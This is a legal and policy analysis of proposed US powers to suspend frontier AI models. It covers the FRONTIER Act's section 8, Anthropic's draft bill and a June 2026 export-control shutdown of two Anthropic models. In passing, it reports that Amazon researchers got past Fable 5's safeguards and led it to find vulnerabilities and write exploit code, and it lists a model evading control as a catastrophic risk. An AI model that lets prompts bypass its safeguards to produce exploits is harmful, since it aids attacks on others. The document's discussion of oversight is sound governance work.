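The US Administrative Procedure Act, which applies by default, lets an agency suspend a license only after giving the holder written notice of the problem and a chance to fix it. The agency can skip these steps if the holder acted willfully or if public health, interest or safety requires faster action (5 U.S.C. 558(c)). The rule doesn't limit how long a suspension lasts or set a deadline for a hearing, so an AI statute would need to do both.

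Besides the AI Kill Switch Act, three federal proposals from 2026 would let the government stop a model. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act is the only one of the three with a published text. Anthropic's draft bill is private, and outsiders know it mainly through a Politico report of October 16, which Reuters repeated.

Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, have been negotiating the third. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block the release of certain models it judges unsafe, and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators were also debating whether the Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*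 (2026). They had published no text by mid-September, and none appears to have come out since. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill by the end of September. In November, Cruz was hoping for common ground in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### What the authority has to find

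Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", where imminent means "present or impending". Under the Act, the risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must materially contribute to a single incident that meets a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve help with a weapon that isn't publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control.

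Read literally, this requires the risk to be imminent, but not the harm. A model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen presents a risk today, even if nobody could carry out an attack for two years. A developer's lawyers would argue that Congress used "imminent" in its ordinary sense, to mean harm that is about to happen. A court could accept either reading, and the choice would decide many cases.

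Drug enforcement shows how much can depend on the definition of an emergency. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may immediately suspend a doctor's, pharmacy's or distributor's registration to handle controlled drugs if it finds an imminent danger to public health or safety (21 U.S.C. 824(d)). In 2016, Congress defined that danger as a substantial likelihood of an immediate threat of death, serious bodily harm or drug abuse. The DEA's chief administrative law judge, John Mulrooney, later wrote that the change made it "all but logically impossible" to suspend a drug company in this way. Distributors ship pills that may pass through several hands before they harm anyone, so the threat from a particular shipment rarely looks immediate. But the *Washington Post* found that suspensions had already fallen from 65 in fiscal year 2011 to nine in 2014, so the new definition can't explain the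 whole decline.

AI developers are often just as far removed from the eventual harm. A better test would be how soon the authority has to act to prevent the harm. If a developer plans to publish a dangerous model's weights on Friday, the authority has to act before then to prevent misuse, even if the misuse is years away.

The Secretary must put the finding in writing, with its factual basis and the main reasons for it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the finding must also include a technical assessment that applies them. But section 8 doesn't require the Secretary to publish any methods, so a Secretary who hasn't published any doesn't have to prepare an assessment. Congress could fix this by requiring the Secretary to publish methods within 180 days, the deadline the Act already sets for several other rules.

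Much of the evidence would come from outside the government. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the evaluators in Anthropic's draft would have the same deadline for reporting to Commerce. Section 8 applies to every frontier developer, but only the largest have to retain an IVO. For smaller developers, the Secretary would have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and the government's own testing.

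An order can be limited to particular users, purposes or means of access, or apply only while a specified safeguard is missing. For example, the Secretary could stop a model from answering questions about laboratory work but still let hospitals use it for discharge letters.

### The 50-casualty and $1 billion thresholds

Anthropic's draft uses the same two figures but covers fewer dangers. According to Reuters, the harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. By that description, the draft would not cover a model that helped make a chemical weapon unless one of those three dangers was also present.

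The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that critics think the thresholds are too high, and points out that Anthropic would itself be subject to the rules it drafted. Baker Botts notes that none of the incidents that leading developers have recently disclosed caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. An order would still be possible, because the finding it requires concerns what a model might do next. But after another incident like the Hugging Face break-in, the Secretary would have to show that it pointed to something much worse.

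The figures also produce odd results because they specify only the size of the harm, and its probability is covered only by the word "material". A model with a 1 percent chance of contributing to 60 deaths in one incident, or 0.6 deaths on average, could exceed the casualty threshold if a court considered 1 percent material, while a model certain to contribute to 40 deaths in one incident would fall below it. The single-incident rule may also exclude harm spread across many people. If an unsupervised model stole $200 from each of 10 million people, the total would be $2 billion, but a court might treat each theft as a separate incident.

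Financial loss may not count as property damage either. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The insurance analytics company Parametrix estimated that the outage cost the largest US companies $5.4 billion, but much of that loss came from interrupted business. The FRONTIER Act counts damage to intangible property and excludes falls in share value, but it doesn't mention lost sales. If a model caused a similar outage, lawyers could argue for months about whether the damage reached $1 billion.

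The best argument for the thresholds is that an official could use this power to take a company's main product off the market in an afternoon. A low threshold would tempt officials to use it against a model that embarrassed them or a company that had offended the president. Other laws already deal with smaller harms. The figures are also close to those in California's frontier AI law, so developers already have to assess their models against similar ones. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* supposes that the drafters set the thresholds about as low as they thought politically possible, and welcomes having any at all.

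That argument justifies a high threshold for stopping a model completely, but not for every smaller restriction. A licensing statute could give the authority a second power for breaches of license conditions. If an inspector found model weights on an unsecured server, the authority could bar the developer from copying or transferring them for 14 days without estimating how many people could die if they were stolen.

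### Who decides, an official or a judge

The FRONTIER Act gives the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary for AI Security, who leads the technical work, but may issue an order against the Under Secretary's advice. The Secretary may also decline to act, even after an IVO has reported an imminent risk. A cabinet member can act quickly, but the president can dismiss them at any time, and they hear from the companies involved.

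Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal district judge in Washington, DC, to halt a model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* quotes a company spokesperson as saying the proposal would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

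Anthropic has an interest here, since the government forced it to suspend two models in June. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relays a Punchbowl report, lists an ongoing injunction power for Commerce among the points in the Senate talks that Anthropic objected to. That interest doesn't make the argument for a judge wrong. Having a judge decide independently before the order takes effect is the best protection against a political decision.

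Getting a judge's approval need not take long. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side. The order normally lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it for a similar period. In March 1979, a judge in Wisconsin took about a day to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September, after other publications had printed similar information.

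The judge in that case had an article to read, but in an AI case the government might have only a test result that experts dispute, and a judge without technical staff would have to decide overnight what it meant. Many judges would defer to the government, which would weaken the protection, but one who refused might let a developer publish weights that nobody could recall. A compromise would let an official issue an order that took effect immediately but expired after seven days unless a judge extended it, which would give the judge time to hear both sides.

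The FRONTIER Act would also make section 8 the only means by which any federal official, including the president, could limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could still use another law for another reason, as long as catastrophic risk was not a substantial part of that reason. No other law would authorize a limit based on imminent catastrophic risk unless it expressly referred to section 8. If Congress passed the act and later created frontier AI licenses, the licensing statute would therefore have to mention section 8, or a court might refuse to enforce an emergency suspension under that statute.

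### Notice before the order takes effect

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination and no technical assessment. Before issuing it, the Secretary has to give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too immediate to allow this. In that case, the Secretary has to explain the decision in writing when serving the order, then promptly give the developer a chance to fix the problem. The Act sets no minimum notice period, so officials could call an hour ahead and claim to have complied.

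Aviation law has a better check on claims of urgency. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend a pilot's or airline's certificate if safety requires it (49 U.S.C. 44709). It normally has to explain the charges and hear the holder first, and an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a separate agency, puts the order on hold. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the hearing and make the order effective at once. The holder then has 48 hours to ask the NTSB to review whether there is an emergency. The NTSB must rule on that request within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60 days.

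An AI statute should copy that five-day review. Deciding whether a danger can wait a few weeks is much easier than deciding whether a model is safe, and an outsider can do it quickly. Under section 8, a developer that should have received notice but didn't could object only at the hearing on the whole order, perhaps a month after its model had gone offline.

Giving the developer notice also carries a risk, because someone at the company could publish or move the weights before the order arrived. The notice could require the developer to keep the weights where they were, unpublished, for the few days it took to respond, but let it carry on with everything else.

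### How long an order lasts

A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. To keep the model suspended after that, the Secretary must make the full written finding and then issue a final order before the provisional order ends. A final order lasts 90 days. The table shows the slowest sequence if the developer asks for a hearing, with days counted from when it receives the provisional order.

| Day | What happens |
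|---|---|
| 0 | The provisional order takes effect |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to notify Congress, if the Secretary issued the order on day 0 |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and rule |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it |
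| About 225 | The first renewal lapses |

A developer can shorten a provisional order by asking for a hearing early, since the order also lapses seven days after the Secretary rules on the hearing. If it asks on day 1, the Secretary must rule by day 31, and the order ends by day 38 unless a final order replaces it.

The Act gives the government a reason to act quickly. If a developer has asked for a hearing in time, the Secretary cannot issue a final order before ruling on it. If the Secretary has not ruled by day 45, the provisional order lapses, and the Secretary may not issue another to stop the same activity unless the facts are materially different. The DEA has much less reason to hurry. Its emergency suspensions last until the agency's proceedings and any court review are over, unless the agency withdraws them or a court dissolves them, so a slow case keeps a pharmacy closed for longer.

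Renewals are the weak point of section 8. Each requires a new finding based on the facts at the time, but the Act doesn't limit the number of renewals or give the developer another hearing within the department. With two renewals, an order could last about 315 days, longer than many frontier models stay competitive. By then the Secretary would in effect have revoked permission without following a revocation procedure. A licensing statute should require the authority to begin revocation proceedings by the second renewal or let the order lapse.

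### The hearing and the burden of proof

At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan summarizes this as the burden of justifying the order, which may make it sound heavier than it is. The Act doesn't define adequate evidence, but nuclear law uses the same phrase. When the NRC makes a suspension effective immediately, the license holder can ask a presiding officer to lift the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" rather than adequate evidence (10 CFR 2.202). The NRC has described adequate evidence as reasonably trustworthy information that would lead a cautious person to believe the charges. This is close to the standard police must meet to make an arrest, and it doesn't require showing that the charges are probably true.

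If experts were evenly divided over whether a model gave real help to weapon makers, the Secretary might well meet this standard but could not show that the danger was more likely than not. A low standard is reasonable for the first few weeks, when nobody has had time to investigate, but it is much harder to justify for an order in its fifth month. The authority should have to show that the danger is more likely than not before it issues a final order, and again for each renewal.

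Evidence about a licensee's conduct meets any of these standards more easily. On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant plainly wasn't following its own rules, so the NRC didn't have to predict an accident. An AI authority would be in the same position if a developer had switched off the monitoring that its license required.

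The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary choose the hearing officer, so the department that issued the order would also judge it. A hearing before an official from a separate agency, as in aviation, would be fairer and need not take longer. The Act would also require the Secretary to give the developer all the information on which the order was based, with no stated exception for classified material. A Secretary who had learned of the danger from a spy might leave that evidence out and lose the hearing. Letting lawyers with security clearances read classified evidence on the developer's behalf would avoid this problem.

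### When a court can step in

No court may review or pause a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one. If the provisional order lapses without a final order, no court can ever decide whether the Secretary had the facts right. The Act makes an exception for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority, violates the Constitution. This exception may not cover a developer who accepts the statute but argues that the Secretary had no good reason to skip notice in its case.

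Once the order is final, the developer can sue, but only in the federal district court in Washington, DC, with an appeal to the DC Circuit. The judge must set a schedule within 10 days of the filing. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge pauses it, which is allowed only if the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Under this standard, the judge reviews whether the Secretary reasoned sensibly from the evidence, so a judge who would have decided the other way may still have to uphold the order. The Act requires the court to move quickly but sets no deadline for its judgment, so a 90-day order could end before the court rules.

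| Power | Who can stop the activity | Earliest outside check | How long the stop can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A court, once there is a final order | 45 days, then any number of 90-day periods |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The judge, before the stop | Press reports don't mention a limit |
| Aviation | FAA | NTSB, within five days of a request | Through the appeal, unless the NTSB finds no emergency |
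| Nuclear power | NRC | A presiding officer within the agency, on request | Until the NRC lifts it or a ruling overturns it |
| Controlled drugs | DEA | A court, which can dissolve the suspension | Until the agency's case and any court review end |

Section 8 delays court review longer than these other arrangements do, and that delay is its most vulnerable feature. If judges treated releasing a model as speech, they would find it hard to reconcile a wait of up to 45 days with the prompt court decision that *Freedman v. Maryland* requires. Congress could remove the problem by letting the district court hear a request to pause a provisional order within a week.

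### Getting the order lifted

Every order under section 8 must state the conditions for lifting it and describe any repair that would remove the danger. The Secretary must lift the order, wholly or partly, once those conditions are met or the danger has passed, and must answer a developer's request to lift it within 14 days. The Act doesn't specify what happens if the Secretary misses that deadline. Since a provisional order lapses when the Secretary is too slow, an unanswered request could also end the order, or at least give the developer a right to go straight to court.

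Conditions for lifting a suspension work best when they concern something an inspector can check. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the FAA grounded 171 planes. Less than three weeks later it approved an inspection procedure, and each plane could fly again once it had passed. The 2019 grounding of the whole 737 MAX fleet, after two crashes, lasted 20 months in the United States because Boeing had to redesign flight-control software and the FAA had to evaluate it. A suspension over a stolen password would resemble the 2024 grounding, while one over a dangerous capability would be closer to the 2019 grounding, because the developer would have to retrain the model and show that the capability was gone.

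For capabilities, the order should name the test, who will run it and the result needed to pass. It should not reveal the test questions, because the developer could then train the model to pass without making it safer.

Section 8 makes repairs harder than they need to be. Besides modified versions of the model, an order covers by default any later model trained in substantial part on the model's outputs. This prevents a developer from evading the order with a near copy. But a repaired model is also a modified version, so if the order bans internal use, the developer can't run it to test the repair. An order should always permit repair work and testing on isolated machines, with an inspector present if necessary.

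### What due process requires

The Constitution's guarantee of due process sets a minimum for these procedures. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government had to hold a hearing before ending George Eldridge's disability benefits. The Court weighed the importance of the benefits to him against the government's interest, including the cost of more hearings. It also considered the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it. The Court decided that a hearing afterward was enough, partly because the decision to end benefits rested on fairly reliable medical reports and Eldridge would receive back pay if he won.

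In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York officials suspended harness racing trainer John Barchi's license for 15 days after a post-race test found a stimulant in his horse's system. The Supreme Court held that they could act before a full hearing because the test gave them good reason to believe he was at fault. But it found the suspension unconstitutional because the law set no deadline for the hearing and gave officials up to 30 days afterward to decide, so Barchi could have served his entire suspension before anyone ruled on it.

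How soon the hearing must be held depends on the evidence. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Court upheld a law that could make a suspended bank official wait 90 days for a decision. A grand jury had already indicted Mallen, so people outside the agency had examined the accusation.

A developer under a provisional order would get a decision by day 40, much sooner than Mallen did. But the Secretary could issue the order without any outside finding. The decision could also come with only five days of the order left, which is uncomfortably close to what happened to Barchi. A court would probably uphold the procedure in a real emergency, and more readily if an IVO had reported the danger, because the report would serve some of the purpose of Mallen's indictment.

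If the model is already in use, a suspension could cost the developer a lot of money. If the model earns $50 million a day, the developer would have lost $2 billion by day 40, and section 8 provides no compensation if the order was a mistake, whereas Eldridge could have recovered his benefits. The risk of error is also high, because tests of dangerous capabilities are often ambiguous. But people may be using the model to cause harm every day it stays online. That justifies suspending the license before the hearing, though the hearing should begin within days.

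Customers would have no constitutional right to a hearing of their own. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the Supreme Court held that nursing home residents had no constitutional right to be heard before the government ended the home's eligibility for public payments, even though they might have to move. A hospital that depended on a suspended model would be in much the same position. The statute could still let the hospital submit evidence about how the suspension would affect patients, which the authority would need to design a narrower order.

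When a model has not yet been released, the developer may have no protected interest. Under *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), a protected interest requires a legitimate claim to a benefit, not just a hope of receiving it. A developer waiting for its first deployment license has little more than hope if the authority has broad discretion to refuse. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires no license, so an order would take away developers' existing freedom to use their own property. A developer that already held a deployment license would have a similar claim. This is one reason for Mark and Scher's advice to define when a developer's entitlement begins. Under a simple rule, each license would create an entitlement only to the activity it covers, starting on the day it is granted.

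Blocking a release makes the developer lose time rather than existing customers. That loss can still be serious, because a provisional order followed by one final order could last 135 days. If the length of tasks that AI models can handle doubles every four months, competitors' models could by then handle tasks more than twice as long as when the first order began.

The government also has less reason to hurry when outsiders can't yet use the model. It should normally give notice and hold a hearing before blocking a planned release. It would need to act before a hearing only if the model were already dangerous inside the company, as in the July 2026 break-in, or if the developer were about to publish the weights. A licensing statute could leave time for the hearing by requiring developers to tell the authority about each release at least 30 days ahead.

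## The June 2026 suspension of two Anthropic models

The US government has already forced a developer to take frontier models offline, without the emergency powers Congress is now considering. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export control law, which governs what American companies may send abroad, against two Anthropic models. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had not needed a license to release the models, so there was none to suspend. Instead, the department created a license requirement overnight, which had the same effect as a suspension for 18 days.

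### From the release to the shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5, meant for the public, had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the company had tested Fable 5 with the government before release and had the government's approval to deploy it.

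Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

Accounts of the next few days conflict. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports the claim of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and the company refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune, in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. But Fortune also cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued with senior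 officials by phone about how serious the bypass was. Anthropic therefore probably knew of the complaint before the order came, even if nobody had warned it what the government would do.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license," he wrote, in the text published in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered exports of either model to any country and transfers to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. It kept its older models available.

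Freifeld reported that Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models. Lutnick gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) responded to the concern as the company understood it, arguing that the bypass was narrow, had exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities, and gave users nothing they couldn't get from other public models. The company added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to such bypasses, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

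Anthropic later reported that every other model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit code. This is important evidence if it is right, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. The government could also have worried that the same trick would give access to more dangerous abilities than the ones Amazon found. Neither Amazon's report nor the government's assessment appears to be public, so outsiders can't settle the point. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with Anthropic in an open letter on June 14.

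### How the models came back

Commerce first eased the restrictions on June 26, when Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to the organizations on an attached list or to its own and their foreign employees. The list had more than 100 US institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and that Fable 5 stayed under the original restriction. The model with fewer safeguards returned first, which makes sense because Commerce could name everyone who would use Mythos 5 and could not do so for a public product.

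On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 was back in public use the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than the old safeguards did. Anthropic says testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If CAISI did think that of the old safeguards, the department needs to explain better why it had to act within hours.

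The withdrawal came with conditions. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). In a letter seen by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic also publicly promised to give government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing.

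These commitments work much like the conditions of a license, since Anthropic can lose permission by breaking them. But they come with no end date, no published definition of a breach, and no right to a hearing before the requirement returns. A licensing statute could have imposed the same duties and included all three.

### How export law reached access to a model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export rules for products with both civilian and military uses. Normally it lists an item publicly and requires a license to send it to certain countries. It can also tell one company privately that a particular export now needs a license, in what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that BIS has used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and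 chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but it describes the breadth of the Anthropic letter as unprecedented.

Lutnick's letter covered foreign nationals from every country, although the rule he relied on (15 CFR 744.22) concerns military intelligence users in a defined set of countries. Legion LegalTech, a Californian legal software company, could no longer use Fable 5 for developers working in Canada. Britain's AI Security Institute, which was testing the models, also lost access, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

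The letter applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. Citizens and lawful permanent residents don't count as foreign persons. The rule applies to, for example, a French engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the model's weights. Rozenshtein points out that such a ban may exclude some of the people needed to repair the model.

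The rule fits ordinary users much less well, because they send a question to Anthropic's computers and receive an answer without seeing the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a "release". BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology isn't a release unless the technology is actually revealed, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

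Commerce could make two arguments in response. The first is that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the replies, a practice called distillation. The second is that individual replies may count as controlled technology. An earlier Just Security article noted that someone in a restricted country could try to get code for a missile guidance system through an ordinary web page. This second argument would support a ban on certain kinds of replies. It would support cutting off all foreign users only if Anthropic's filters couldn't block those replies, which the two sides disputed. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

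### Little procedure and little court review

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act, which sets rules that bind other agencies (50 U.S.C. 4821). The exemption removes the duty to give a license holder notice and a chance to fix the problem before suspending a license, and the duty to seek public comment on new rules. It also removes the ordinary right to ask a court whether a decision was arbitrary.

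Other departments may have no say either. The State, Defense and Energy Departments review applications for export licenses, but the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval, according to S&P Global (2026). *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), signed by four House members from both parties, had already asked whether Commerce had skipped the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets for controls on emerging technology. The Act helps the department's case because it mentions informing a company that it needs a license as one kind of interim control. But it provides for such controls on technologies that the government has already identified through a formal process, and Lutnick's critics doubt that this happened. Two of the four signers, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, later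 sponsored the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act.

Courts can still hear claims that an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers, though claims that it exceeded its powers rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged its place on an export blacklist. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that the 2018 Act ruled out ordinary review and asked only whether the department had plainly exceeded its authority. The company failed to get an injunction.

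Legion sued on June 23, arguing that Lutnick's order went beyond the 2018 Act. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later. Courts usually dismiss a case once the disputed order is withdrawn, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose it, which gives Legion a reason to continue. Anthropic did not join the lawsuit. A company that meets officials daily to get its product back has good reason not to sue them, so even a broad right to sue may go unused during negotiations.

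### The voluntary framework and GPT-5.6

Ten days before the Anthropic order, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary 30-day review of frontier models. The order states that nothing in the relevant section should be read to "authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Lutnick's letter didn't strictly contradict this, because the disclaimer limits only what officials can do under that section, and he acted under a separate statute. But a developer who read the disclaimer on June 2 could reasonably have concluded that the government would not require permission for a release.

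OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. At the government's request, it released the model that day only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. No law required OpenAI to delay the broad launch, but Anthropic had just lost two products in one evening. Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes OpenAI as saying it did not "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default". The administration approved a broad launch 12 days later, on July 8.

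The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August and decided not to publish it. A developer may learn the terms from officials, but its customers and competitors can't check whether the government applies the same terms to every developer.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because the president now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early, and when the public can use it. Some of the evidence comes from officials. Lutnick announced on June 30 that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House committee that BIS had ways to restrict a model's spread if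 its developer ignored the voluntary path, and that companies now knew this.

Anthropic needed a license to serve foreign users between June 12 and June 30. OpenAI did not need one for GPT-5.6, since it could have lawfully refused the government's request. But a request is much harder to refuse when the official making it can impose a license requirement that same evening and a court is unlikely to intervene. "De facto licensing" therefore fairly describes the position of the few companies with the most capable models, at least when they release one. It doesn't describe training, which no developer needs permission to do.

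The worry about favoritism is harder to assess. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In mid-June, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. These facts make retaliation plausible but don't prove it. A department that keeps its evidence and criteria secret has no good way to rebut the charge.

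The defense of the order starts from the argument, set out in Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, that export controls have always covered software and intangible technology. If officials think a bypass could give foreign users a cyberweapon, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical dispute afterward. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. The restriction ended within three weeks, after Anthropic repaired the specific weakness. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

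Well before Commerce used export controls in this dispute, the legal memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* had ranked them among the more promising ways to license AI under existing law. The memorandum also warned that a president should not normally create a comprehensive licensing program without Congress.

The order may thus have been a defensible response to what officials knew on June 12, but the practice that grew up around it still gives them too much unreviewed power over releases. The order's main legal weakness is how many people it covered. Commerce could have required Anthropic to block the reported technique, or to switch off Fable 5's cybersecurity functions for a week while CAISI tested it, without disrupting hundreds of millions of users. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, asks for proportionate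 remedies and a standard process for evaluating models.

### The same case under the FRONTIER Act

If Lutnick had issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on June 12, it would have expired after 45 days, on July 27. The actual restriction ended on day 18, so the Act's time limit would not have brought the models back any sooner. If Anthropic had asked for a hearing on June 13, the Secretary would have had until July 13 to rule, and no court could have examined the facts before a final order. A five-day outside review of the emergency, like the one in aviation, would have produced an answer by about June 19, and it is the only one of these checks that would have come before the restriction ended.

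The Act would also have helped Anthropic by requiring Lutnick to put his preliminary findings in writing, give notice or explain why he couldn't, and list the repairs required to lift the order. Anthropic would then have known on the first evening whether a better filter would end the order.

He might not have been able to issue the order at all. The Act counts a cyberattack toward catastrophic risk only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, but the worry about Fable 5 was that human hackers would use it as a tool. The Act also wouldn't clearly prevent a repeat of June. It would make its procedure the only way to impose restrictions based on imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick's stated reason was diversion to foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could give the same reason and send another letter with no end date. To prevent that, Congress would have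 to amend export control law itself, either by excluding ordinary use of a model from the definition of an export or by requiring a deadline and court review for any letter that cuts off such use.

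## Renewal and revocation while enforcement proceedings are open

Emergency orders are for dangers that can't wait, but most enforcement cases will move more slowly. A case against a developer that skipped a required test, or kept a copy of its weights on a poorly protected server, could easily outlast a one-year license. The statute has to specify what happens to the license, and to any renewal application, until the case is decided.

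### From investigation to final decision

A case usually starts as an investigation, and the authority brings a formal charge if it thinks it can prove a violation. After a hearing, the authority decides, and the developer can appeal to a court. The decision becomes final when the appeal fails or the deadline to appeal passes. The rules below would suit most cases.

| Stage | The current license | A pending renewal application |
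|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Continues unchanged | Decide it on time, or renew for about three months if the investigation concerns a condition for renewal |
| Formal charge | Continues | Renew briefly, with conditions related to the charge |
| Decision under appeal | If revoked, new training stops, but existing services continue until a court decides whether to pause the revocation | Hold it undecided |
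| Final decision | Ends if revoked, or continues with any lesser sanction | Refuse it after a revocation, or renew for a full term if the developer is cleared |

An investigation shows only that the authority has questions about a developer's conduct. Anyone can prompt one with a complaint, so if open investigations blocked renewals, a competitor could delay a developer's renewal by filing a complaint. The argument for waiting until the investigation ends is that the developer could later claim that a full renewal meant the authority had accepted its conduct. The statute can prevent this by providing that a renewal doesn't excuse earlier violations.

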